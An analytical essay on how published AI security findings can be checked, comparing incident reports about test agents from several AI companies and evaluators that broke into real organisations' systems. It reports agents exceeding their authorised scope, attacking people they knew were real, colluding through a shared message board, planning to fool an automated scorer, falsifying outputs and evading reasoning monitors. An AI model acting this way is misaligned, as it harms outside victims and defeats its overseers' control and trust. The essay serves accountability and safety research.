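# Transparency, Peer Review and Independent Evaluation of Published AI Security Findings

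## What counts as an AI security finding and what it takes to check one

An AI security finding is a published claim that a system has a weakness, was attacked, or behaved in a way that threatens security, where AI was the faulty system, the attacker's tool, the attacker, or the means of finding the flaw. These findings come from AI companies reporting on their own models, from the firms and government bodies that test those models, and from academics and independent researchers. Other people rely on the findings to repair software or change how they run tests, usually without having seen the evidence. How much an outsider can check varies a great deal.

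Two accounts from August 2026 differ in how far an outside reader could check them. During security tests that year, AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, running programs as they go) had broken into the systems of outside companies. Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, responded with a post titled *Addressing Recent Incidents*. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," the computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular gave one rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations, and wrote that it had made sure the affected parties knew, but it gave no total number of incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had also had an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* listed 19 unauthorised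 actions in 10 of 122 runs, named the two models responsible and dated the activity to 25–28 July. Readers still had to take most of this on trust, but the claims were specific enough to be proved wrong, and GitHub, the code-hosting site where the most serious actions took place, had logs that could be used to check them.

### Terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do something its owner does not allow. One disclosed in 2021 in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs, let strangers run commands on other people's servers. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, such as the tools criminals used to take over servers running Log4j. A *proof of concept* is a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real. For example, a researcher might make the machine open its calculator, which is harmless but which no stranger should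 be able to do. Because turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take little extra work, researchers disagree about whether to publish one before a fix exists.

A *CVE number* is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the Log4j flaw. CyberDefenders' *What Is a CVE?* explains that before these numbers existed, two security tools could use the same description for different flaws, or count one flaw twice under different names.

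An *indicator of compromise* is a technical trace of an attack, such as a network address or a file's fingerprint. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) describes how defenders use these traces to identify, follow and block malicious activity. For example, in one of the tests that went wrong, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. With the package's name and fingerprint, any Python user could check whether their system was one of the 15.

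A *transcript* is the record of a run, which is one agent's attempt at a task. It includes the agent's actions and often the reasoning it wrote between them. In the incidents that Anthropic examined in a long assessment later in 2026, including the PyPI upload, each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Four kinds of finding

Some findings concern a weakness in an AI system or its defences, such as a phrasing that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules. The official CVE definition, reproduced in NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), describes a vulnerability as a weakness in the computational logic of software or hardware, which engineers typically fix by changing code. This fits the chatbot example poorly, because there is no faulty line of code to fix. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting system, therefore uses the broader word *flaw* for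 any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to breach a safety or security policy. Weak defences count too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

In a misuse case, a person uses a model for fraud or a break-in, and the model may be working as designed. The evidence is in the account records of the company that serves the model and on the victims' machines, and the hard part is often identifying the person.

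When an agent acts beyond its authorised scope, there may be no human attacker. A checker needs to know what the agent's operators had authorised, so the agent's instructions are evidence as well as its actions. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions included the false statement that Claude had no internet access, and they did not list the systems it was allowed to attack.

Flaws that AI has found in other software are the easiest findings to check, at least one at a time. The software exists apart from the model, so its owner can run the proof of concept and see what happens. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine came up with it.

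A single event can fall under several of these headings. Irregular built its scenario to measure potential misuse, testing whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's database, but the result was a case of agents exceeding their scope. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, unlike Anthropic's, got onto the internet through a previously unknown software vulnerability. The OpenAI incident therefore involves a claim about software and a claim about how agents behave, which need separate proof.

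### What a check can settle

An AI security finding can contain several claims, each of which needs its own check. A report can be right that a break-in took place but wrong about why, or it can be right about both but leave other questions unanswered.

The best confirmation that an event happened comes from someone who holds a separate record of it. In AISI's case, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and a human maintainer had seen the malicious code and rejected it. Anthropic's first disclosure had less independent confirmation. Axios reported that the two affected organisations the company reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic named none of the victims, so the public case rested on Anthropic's own transcripts. A company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own product, which makes this gap less worrying. A claimed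 weakness in a model needs different evidence. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel ask reporters to supply the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, for bad outputs, how often they appear.

The stated cause deserves more suspicion. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, and the evidence was that Claude had said so in its reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. If the mistaken belief had been driving the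 attacks, weakening it should have reduced them.

AISI's researchers ran the same kind of test on their own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the targeted maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. That result is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, though the re-runs were simulations and the model may have recognised this.

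The reported size of a finding depends on whether the publisher counts incidents, runs or actions. Anthropic's four incidents covered seven runs, because one incident included four runs against the same target. AISI counted 19 actions across 10 runs and treats them all as one incident. These figures are all correct, but a publisher who gives only one of them can choose the smallest. A rate also needs a denominator, such as the 43 runs AISI reported for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of those runs, which, with the single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, makes AISI's total of ten. The totals match, but both organisations worked from the same records, so the match cannot show that the records are complete.

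Completeness is the hardest thing to establish, because any evidence that a report is incomplete lies in material the publisher left out or never found. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August because they had to assemble files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which an initial scan had found signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is some evidence that it works, at least for incidents like those its designers already knew about.

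The last thing to check is whether the problem was fixed. The owner of ordinary software can run the old proof of concept against the new version, where it should fail. For agents, the check measures how often the harmful behavior still occurs. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That looks like a partial fix, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody can say with confidence what they would do on the real internet.

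### Who does the checking, and how

Longpre and Appel place evaluations on a scale of independence. First-party evaluation takes place inside the company that provides the system, second-party evaluators work under contract to that company, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it. The press uses the labels more loosely. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) is about Irregular, which works with the AI companies as a partner and is therefore second-party on this scale. METR is harder to classify. It signed an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff. On a strict reading, that contract disqualifies METR as a third party, but without it METR would have had no transcripts to read. A more workable test would count investigators as third-party if they neither built the system nor took money to investigate it,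 and METR meets both conditions.

Independence also depends on the claim. AISI is an outsider when it reports how Anthropic's model behaved, but not when the claim is about whether AISI's own test environment was adequately secured.

Checks differ in what they need. Woodward had only Irregular's text, which he checked by *review*, reading for gaps and for claims that do not fit together. Anyone can do this without permission, but it won't catch a false account that is coherent. *Reproduction* repeats a result with the original materials. Järviniemi and colleagues condensed the original transcript into the kind of summary the agent would have worked from, then let the model continue from there with simulated responses in place of the internet. They also made edits along the way to test what caused the result.

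*Replication* uses new materials to test whether a result holds beyond the original case. The same team built 100 new simulated scenarios, gave them to eight models and found that models other than Mythos 5 also launched unsanctioned attacks. This is good evidence that the behaviour was not caused by one badly configured test. The simulations provide no evidence about what happened in July, because even a model that attacks in every simulation may not have attacked real people on a given day.

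That requires someone to examine the raw records, which is *investigation* in the narrow sense. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, obtained about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team took no payment from OpenAI. However, an agreement with the company set the investigation's scope, which excluded checking OpenAI's own report.

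### Why AI makes checking harder

A CVE record identifies the program versions a flaw affects, and a researcher can often keep an old copy to test. AI models are harder to identify and retest. To act on a report, developers need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and from where, but Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Many of the models in these incidents were never generally available. Anthropic's four included an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model, and AISI had switched off safety filters that ordinary customers cannot change. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the internal model chiefly involved and closed it to research, so METR's investigators could not query it. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse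 their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

One run proves little, even with the right model. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in one run after it identified the target as real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic re-ran it from the same transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to Mythos 5's summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. At that rate, someone who ran five samples would have about an even chance of seeing no attack.

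Unlike a crashing program, a model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The AISI team left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of its re-runs of the incident because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative. The team also suspected that Claude Opus 5.5 did well partly because it sensed it might be under evaluation.

The records are often too long for a team to read in full. AISI went back through around 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Investigators therefore use AI for much of the reading, sometimes a model related to the one being investigated, as when Anthropic used Claude to look for Claude's misconduct. The records can also contain false information. Greenblatt reports that in the Hugging Face case,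 agents had falsified some of the outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot.

Publishers never release most of this material. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts of the AISI incident, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Every result that Järviniemi and colleagues report is based on the full transcripts. Anthropic has released one complete transcript from its own incidents, the one from the PyPI run. Only the company and people it approves can read the records of the other six runs.

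## What an incident report must contain for outsiders to test it

When the underlying records stay private, most outsiders can examine only the published report. They can test it where it gives details they can check, such as a network address to look for in their own logs, a date to compare with another company's records, or a total that should equal the sum of its parts. Four reports published between November 2025 and August 2026, two from Anthropic, one from Irregular and one from AISI, differ greatly in how many such details they contain.

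### An espionage campaign without public indicators

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

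According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by The Stack, said such reports normally include domain names, file fingerprints, the dates and origins of phishing emails, and the attackers' tools. Anthropic mentioned network scanners and password crackers but didn't name any. Five weeks earlier, the security company Volexity had published a report, with indicators, on another group that it believed was using language models.

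Indicators such as an attacker's address would have let a network's owner search the September logs and learn whether the group had been there. That would confirm the attack, but it would not show how much of the work an AI did. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from traces such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign, and it conceded that no single data point could be conclusive. Anthropic held far better evidence in the group's requests to Claude, but it published none of them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for prompts, code samples and failures, so that readers could see which tasks the AI had really sped up.

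The figure of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret without that material. Anthropic derived it from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't define a unit of tactical work. The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If the shorter human times go with the shorter Claude times, and the longer with the longer, people accounted for 3 to 5% of the total working time. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework around Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Counting that work would raise the human share.

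Readers could check the attack's speed because Anthropic had published it twice. The full report gave multiple operations per second, while a shorter post with the same title gave thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected the post the next day. Anthropic was vague about how many break-ins succeeded, which left more room for error. CyberScoop's article opened by saying the group had breached at least 30 organisations, though Anthropic had said only that the group targeted about that many.

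Anthropic also gave no public evidence for the attribution to China when it published the report. Klein later listed some for CyberScoop: overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and a working day from nine to six with weekends off. The working hours are weak evidence, since millions of people keep them and anyone can imitate them. The overlaps would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check them without the indicators.

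Klein replied to the complaint about indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helps the defenders who received them, and any recipient could in principle confirm the story, but everyone else has to trust Anthropic. Another defence, from a Hacker News discussion summarised under the title *Anthropic's paper smells like bullshit*, is that indicators go stale because state-backed groups change their infrastructure quickly. Stale indicators are less useful for blocking the next attack, but an organisation checking whether the group broke in last September needs the address the group used then.

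Protecting victims is a better reason for secrecy, though Anthropic gave it in a different case, when it withheld transcripts in July 2026. Transcripts can contain victims' names and passwords. An attacker's address usually reveals less about victims, unless the attacker is using another victim's hijacked server.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, partly answers the criticism. For a network of fake dating apps, it lists domains, a network address with the month in which Anthropic observed it, and the identifiers of two app packages. It explains that the list is incomplete because Anthropic gave Apple and Google the indicators specific to their app stores and published only those it thought belonged to the operators. Several of the hacking cases also include lists of indicators. In one of them, Anthropic linked a Russian-speaking group's attacks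 through hotel Wi-Fi to a report Microsoft published in July, so readers can compare the two companies' accounts of the same method.

The same case supports the argument about staleness, because the group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic returns to the 2025 campaign in a passage on trends but adds no indicators. It calls the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which is more cautious than the original report.

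### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gives outsiders more details to check. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. It named two of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, and described the third as an internal research model. It also gave dates for its response. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it sent notices to Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it had still not reached when it published the report.

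Anthropic's follow-up of 9 September changed this account in ways that readers could not have predicted from the July text. The fourth incident dated from January, whereas Anthropic had earlier put the first ones in April. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model in the Opus 4.7 incident had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The damage looked worse in September, when Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. The company that owned the database would have needed to know about the deletion as well as the reading, because they are different kinds of harm.

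The research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack, and in July Anthropic cautiously interpreted this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. In the follow-up, Anthropic re-ran the end of that attack and the model backed off only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Outsiders could not have done this experiment, but they can check some of Anthropic's other results. In July the company promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run within a week, and the September follow-up announces its release. The analysis refers to moments in the run by number, so readers can look them up. Anthropic counted only three moments, about 1% of the model's actions, at which Mythos 5 clearly interpreted what it saw as a sign of the real internet. When separate copies of the model saw the same outputs one at a time, they judged 79% of them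 to come from real systems. Anyone with the transcript can recount the three moments and repeat the second test with another model on the unredacted outputs.

The day after the follow-up appeared, Anthropic corrected two details in it. PyPI had removed the package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. A careful reader could have spotted the first mistake, because the July report had already given the time as roughly an hour, and anyone with PyPI's own records could confirm it. Outsiders had nothing they could use to check the second.

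After going through about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic said that it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That wording allows for any number of milder cases, and it doesn't define how mild they would have to be. Infosecurity Magazine made the stronger claim that the company had found no additional cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed more activity by its agents on outside websites. According to a New York Times report quoted in Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, this included 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website.

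### Choosing what to count

The number of attacks in the July report depends on what is counted. Anthropic's headline used three, the number of incidents, which is also the number of organisations it counted as affected. There were six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Grouping those four runs as one incident makes sense to the company that owned the systems, but it hides the most interesting fact for researchers studying the model, that it made the same mistake four times.

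The number of organisations affected depends on what counts as an attack. The PyPI package ran on 15 systems, but Anthropic counted only one affected organisation in that incident, the security company whose credentials leaked and whose other systems Claude then entered. If running malicious code on someone's machine counts as an attack, and each machine had a different owner, the total rises from three organisations to as many as 17. That figure could overstate the harm, because Anthropic later said it believed all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to find out whether they are harmful. The research model had scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one, so a report that counted every unauthorised scan would have a headline figure in the thousands.

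The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. In July, six runs out of 141,006 was about one in 23,500, and three incidents out of the same total was about one in 47,000. By September, Anthropic had found a seventh run but had searched 481 million transcripts, which gives one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate for runs. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work, in many of which a break-in was never likely, not because the models had become safer. Using only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access gives about one in 1.3 million.

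Anthropic didn't publish any of these rates, but readers can easily calculate the wrong one. The most useful denominator is July's figure of 141,006, because Anthropic described it as the number of cybersecurity runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. But that figure was too low, because it left out the set of runs that contained the fourth incident. A report that defined and separately listed incidents, runs, organisations and systems would let readers choose the unit that fits their question.

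Adding up figures from different companies may also count the same victim more than once. Irregular ran tests for several of these companies, and its account indicates that models from more than one of them attacked the same real domain. Anthropic found accounts in the affected company's database with names such as "ctf@example.com", which it suspected other AI agents had left behind. ("CTF" stands for capture the flag, the hacking exercise the models were doing.) The same company may therefore appear as a victim in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's reports. Only Irregular could have published a combined total.

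### Irregular's missing total

Irregular's statement that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations does not give the number of simulations. The rate would mean fewer than five incidents in 50,000 simulations, or fewer than 500 in five million.

Irregular did not give a total number of incidents, so readers could not subtract those already public and see that some were missing. It wrote in August that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during Irregular's tests. Willison notes that Google had known about this since July and disclosed it only after The Wall Street Journal got in touch.

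The best of the more specific criticisms Alan Woodward made to The Record is about the cause. A fictional company in one of the tests shared its name with a real domain, and Irregular gives three explanations in its post: human oversight, the fact that the real domain was not widely known, and the fact that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward pointed out that these imply, respectively, a failure of process, an unavoidable limit and an accident of timing. The difference matters because one of Irregular's main remedies is to recheck names before each run. This would catch a domain registered after the test was designed, but if the domain already existed and the first check missed it, a second check of the same kind might miss it too.

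Woodward also objected to Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Irregular's customers are the AI companies, not the businesses that the models broke into, so the statement can be true even though the models broke into those businesses. The notices to "affected parties" are similarly ambiguous. Irregular never specified who those parties were, which is presumably why The Record reported that the post did not say whether the third parties had been told.

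Woodward's charge that Irregular contradicted itself is less convincing. Irregular described the public disclosures as one underlying issue, and elsewhere linked internet access to many incidents at multiple organisations. "Both cannot be true," Woodward said, but the second statement seems to be about the whole industry, including cases such as AISI's in which Irregular played no part. Anthropic's July report is stronger evidence against Irregular's account. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different one. The matching domain name explains the Opus 4.7 attack, but not why Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI or why the research model broke into an unrelated company. Outsiders could check Irregular's claim about a single scenario only because one of its customers, Anthropic, had published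 more than Irregular had.

Two of the customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their own explanations. Both reported a misconfiguration that left the tests connected to the internet, and Anthropic also described a misunderstanding with Irregular. A clearer written agreement would prevent a misunderstanding, but to catch a misconfiguration, someone has to test the connection before the run starts.

### AISI's figures for each model

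AISI's report has enough detail for readers to calculate results for individual models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%, but the rate differed by model. It was 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs), 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35) and zero for the other five models (44 runs).

Readers can also see from the report that the runs behind these percentages were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Its behaviour may therefore have raised the figure for the rest. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI says that the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the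 misbehaviour, because agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught it only when data started leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. Because AISI published both dates, readers can calculate the delay that matters to the people affected, which was up to three days.

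AISI also released a longer technical report, which helps readers judge its statements about harm. The summary calls the most serious attempts unsuccessful. Willison describes a diagram in the technical report that shows a suspicious member of the public running the malicious code in an isolated environment, which the agent then briefly gained access to. Whether this counts as success is debatable, but readers have the facts to debate it. Willison also used the report to challenge AISI's surprise at what had happened. AISI had disclosed that the agents had open internet access and that it had switched off the developers' safety filters, and he thought attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising under those conditions.

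### The four reports compared

The table includes Anthropic's September follow-up together with the July report it corrects. The last column gives the check that outsiders can make when the publisher supplies each kind of entry.

| | Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026, with follow-up | Irregular, August 2026 | AISI, August 2026 | What a reader can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and denominators | About 30 targets, "a handful" of break-ins; no denominator | 3 incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs; later 4 incidents in 7 runs, after a search of 481 million transcripts | No total; fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Whether the parts add up, and how the rate changes with the unit |
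| Dates | Detection in mid-September 2025 | Exact days for the review and notices; months for some break-ins | None for the incidents | Activity on 25–28 July; detection on 28 July | Whether someone else's logs show the same activity, and how long detection took |
| Models | Claude, no version | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early Opus 4.6, an unnamed research model | None | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether the same model repeats the behaviour, if the reader has access to it |
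| Root cause | Attackers who misled Claude about their purpose | A misconfiguration; from September, also the models' biased reasoning and recklessness | Open internet access and a name that matched a real domain | Open internet access, persistent agents, weak monitoring, some faulty prompts | Whether the cause fits every incident, and whether the remedy addresses it |
| Raw evidence | None | One redacted transcript | None | Case descriptions with some of the agents' messages | Whether quotations and counts match the record |
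| Notice to affected parties | "As appropriate" | Two of three organisations by 30 July; all by September | "Affected parties", without details | GitHub, the users whom the agents had contacted, and others | Whether a named recipient confirms it |
| Corrective steps | Account bans, better detection | More monitoring, stricter rules for vendors, new tests | More manual review, repeated name checks | Network controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable | Whether the publisher later shows that the step is in place |
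| Outside review | None announced | Agreement with METR | None announced | METR review planned | Whether someone with the full records reaches the same account |

Some entries are useful only in combination; a date, for example, helps little unless the reader also knows whose logs to search. AISI gave a four-day period and named GitHub, so GitHub, the maintainer and the person who opened the malicious code can each compare the report with what they saw. The November 2025 report names neither a platform nor a victim, and the only date it gives is roughly when Anthropic noticed the campaign.

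The incident reports are all weakest on corrective steps. Woodward criticised Irregular for naming no owners for its improvements and giving no criteria for verifying them. AISI's summary lists more concrete steps but also gives no owners or deadlines. A promise to introduce live monitoring would be easier to test if it included a date and a measure, such as the share of planted violations that the monitor must catch.

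### Publicity or candour

Several critics regarded the November 2025 report as marketing. One security consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest in the matter, since Meta had released such models, but the report does contain promotional material. It describes the campaign as a series of firsts and advises security teams to start using AI for defence, which Anthropic sells.

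The later reports also contain self-flattering passages. In July, Anthropic listed the ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and nearly all of these differences favoured Anthropic. AISI described what had happened as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although its own test had caused the behaviour.

The July report would have been a strange way to seek publicity, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins and the company could probably have kept quiet. The September follow-up was even more damaging to the company. In it, Anthropic withdrew an explanation that had mostly blamed the test environment, and it criticised one of its own training decisions. It had built training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked, then left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because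 employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably made the model less safe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called the follow-up unusually specific for a corporate disclosure. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, described a statement by the company as more candid than most, but objected to phrases such as "motivated reasoning" that attribute intentions to software.

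The publisher's motive is a poor guide to the reliability of a whole report, because the same document can contain damaging admissions and convenient claims. It makes sense to believe the admissions more readily and to ask for evidence for the rest. One convenient claim in July was that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the attacks. When the company tested this, it found that the hacking filters on one of those models, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped all three original incidents. A second safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent, would have stopped only two. The claim mostly held up, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them without the other transcripts.

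Google's decision not to disclose its three break-ins shows one alternative to publishing an imperfect report. The company said they did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Only Google and Irregular held the evidence for these claims, and for two months nobody else knew there was anything to check. The number of incidents a company has published therefore depends on how hard it looked and how willing it was to disclose them, as well as on what its models did. Ranking companies by that number would have put Google ahead of Anthropic for most of the summer.

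## How outside investigators examined the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had less choice than Google about going public, because its victim, Hugging Face, did so first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how autonomous AI agents broke into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. It thought the attacker might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable model with no restrictions, but both guesses were wrong.

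OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack vulnerable software. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it found evidence of its own part in the attack, which it disclosed the next day.

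### Three accounts of one attack

The evidence connecting the two companies is unusually good because each held traces that the other could recognise. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own systems, and then to an account on an outside storage service where agents had left files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Stolen passwords circulate, so a single match could have been a coincidence, but the three matches together leave little doubt about the connection.

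Three detailed accounts followed, from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face had the record of what the attackers did on its machines. On 27 July it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline, along with a replay covering 17,613 logged actions. The company removed credentials and internal server names and made the indicators of compromise generic, which limits what outsiders can check. The logs also couldn't show why the agents had targeted Hugging Face.

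OpenAI's account starts two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on Artifactory asking whether another agent could upload a file it needed, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, and that two days later the agents rebuilt the message board by a different method. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company is the only source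 for most of this history, because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response.

The METR and Redwood team read what the agents wrote to each other and to themselves. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

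OpenAI and the outside investigators give different accounts of why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents thought it might hold material, including solutions, that would help with their tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They didn't submit them because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents could apparently have cheated successfully without going to Hugging Face.

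This explanation relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in its July report. But it also fits what the agents did. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the message board was about ways to fool the scorer.

The accounts are not fully independent of one another. The METR and Redwood team worked from OpenAI's data, and OpenAI drew on the team's findings for its own report. Only Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July dates from before anyone knew who was responsible, so its agreement with the later accounts is more valuable. Hugging Face reported that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset and spread through several server clusters over a weekend, and OpenAI later confirmed both. The number of logged actions in Hugging Face's replay also jumps on the third day, 11 July, when traffic on OpenAI's message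 board peaked.

### Three visits to OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation on 29 July, and it began that evening. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the incident.

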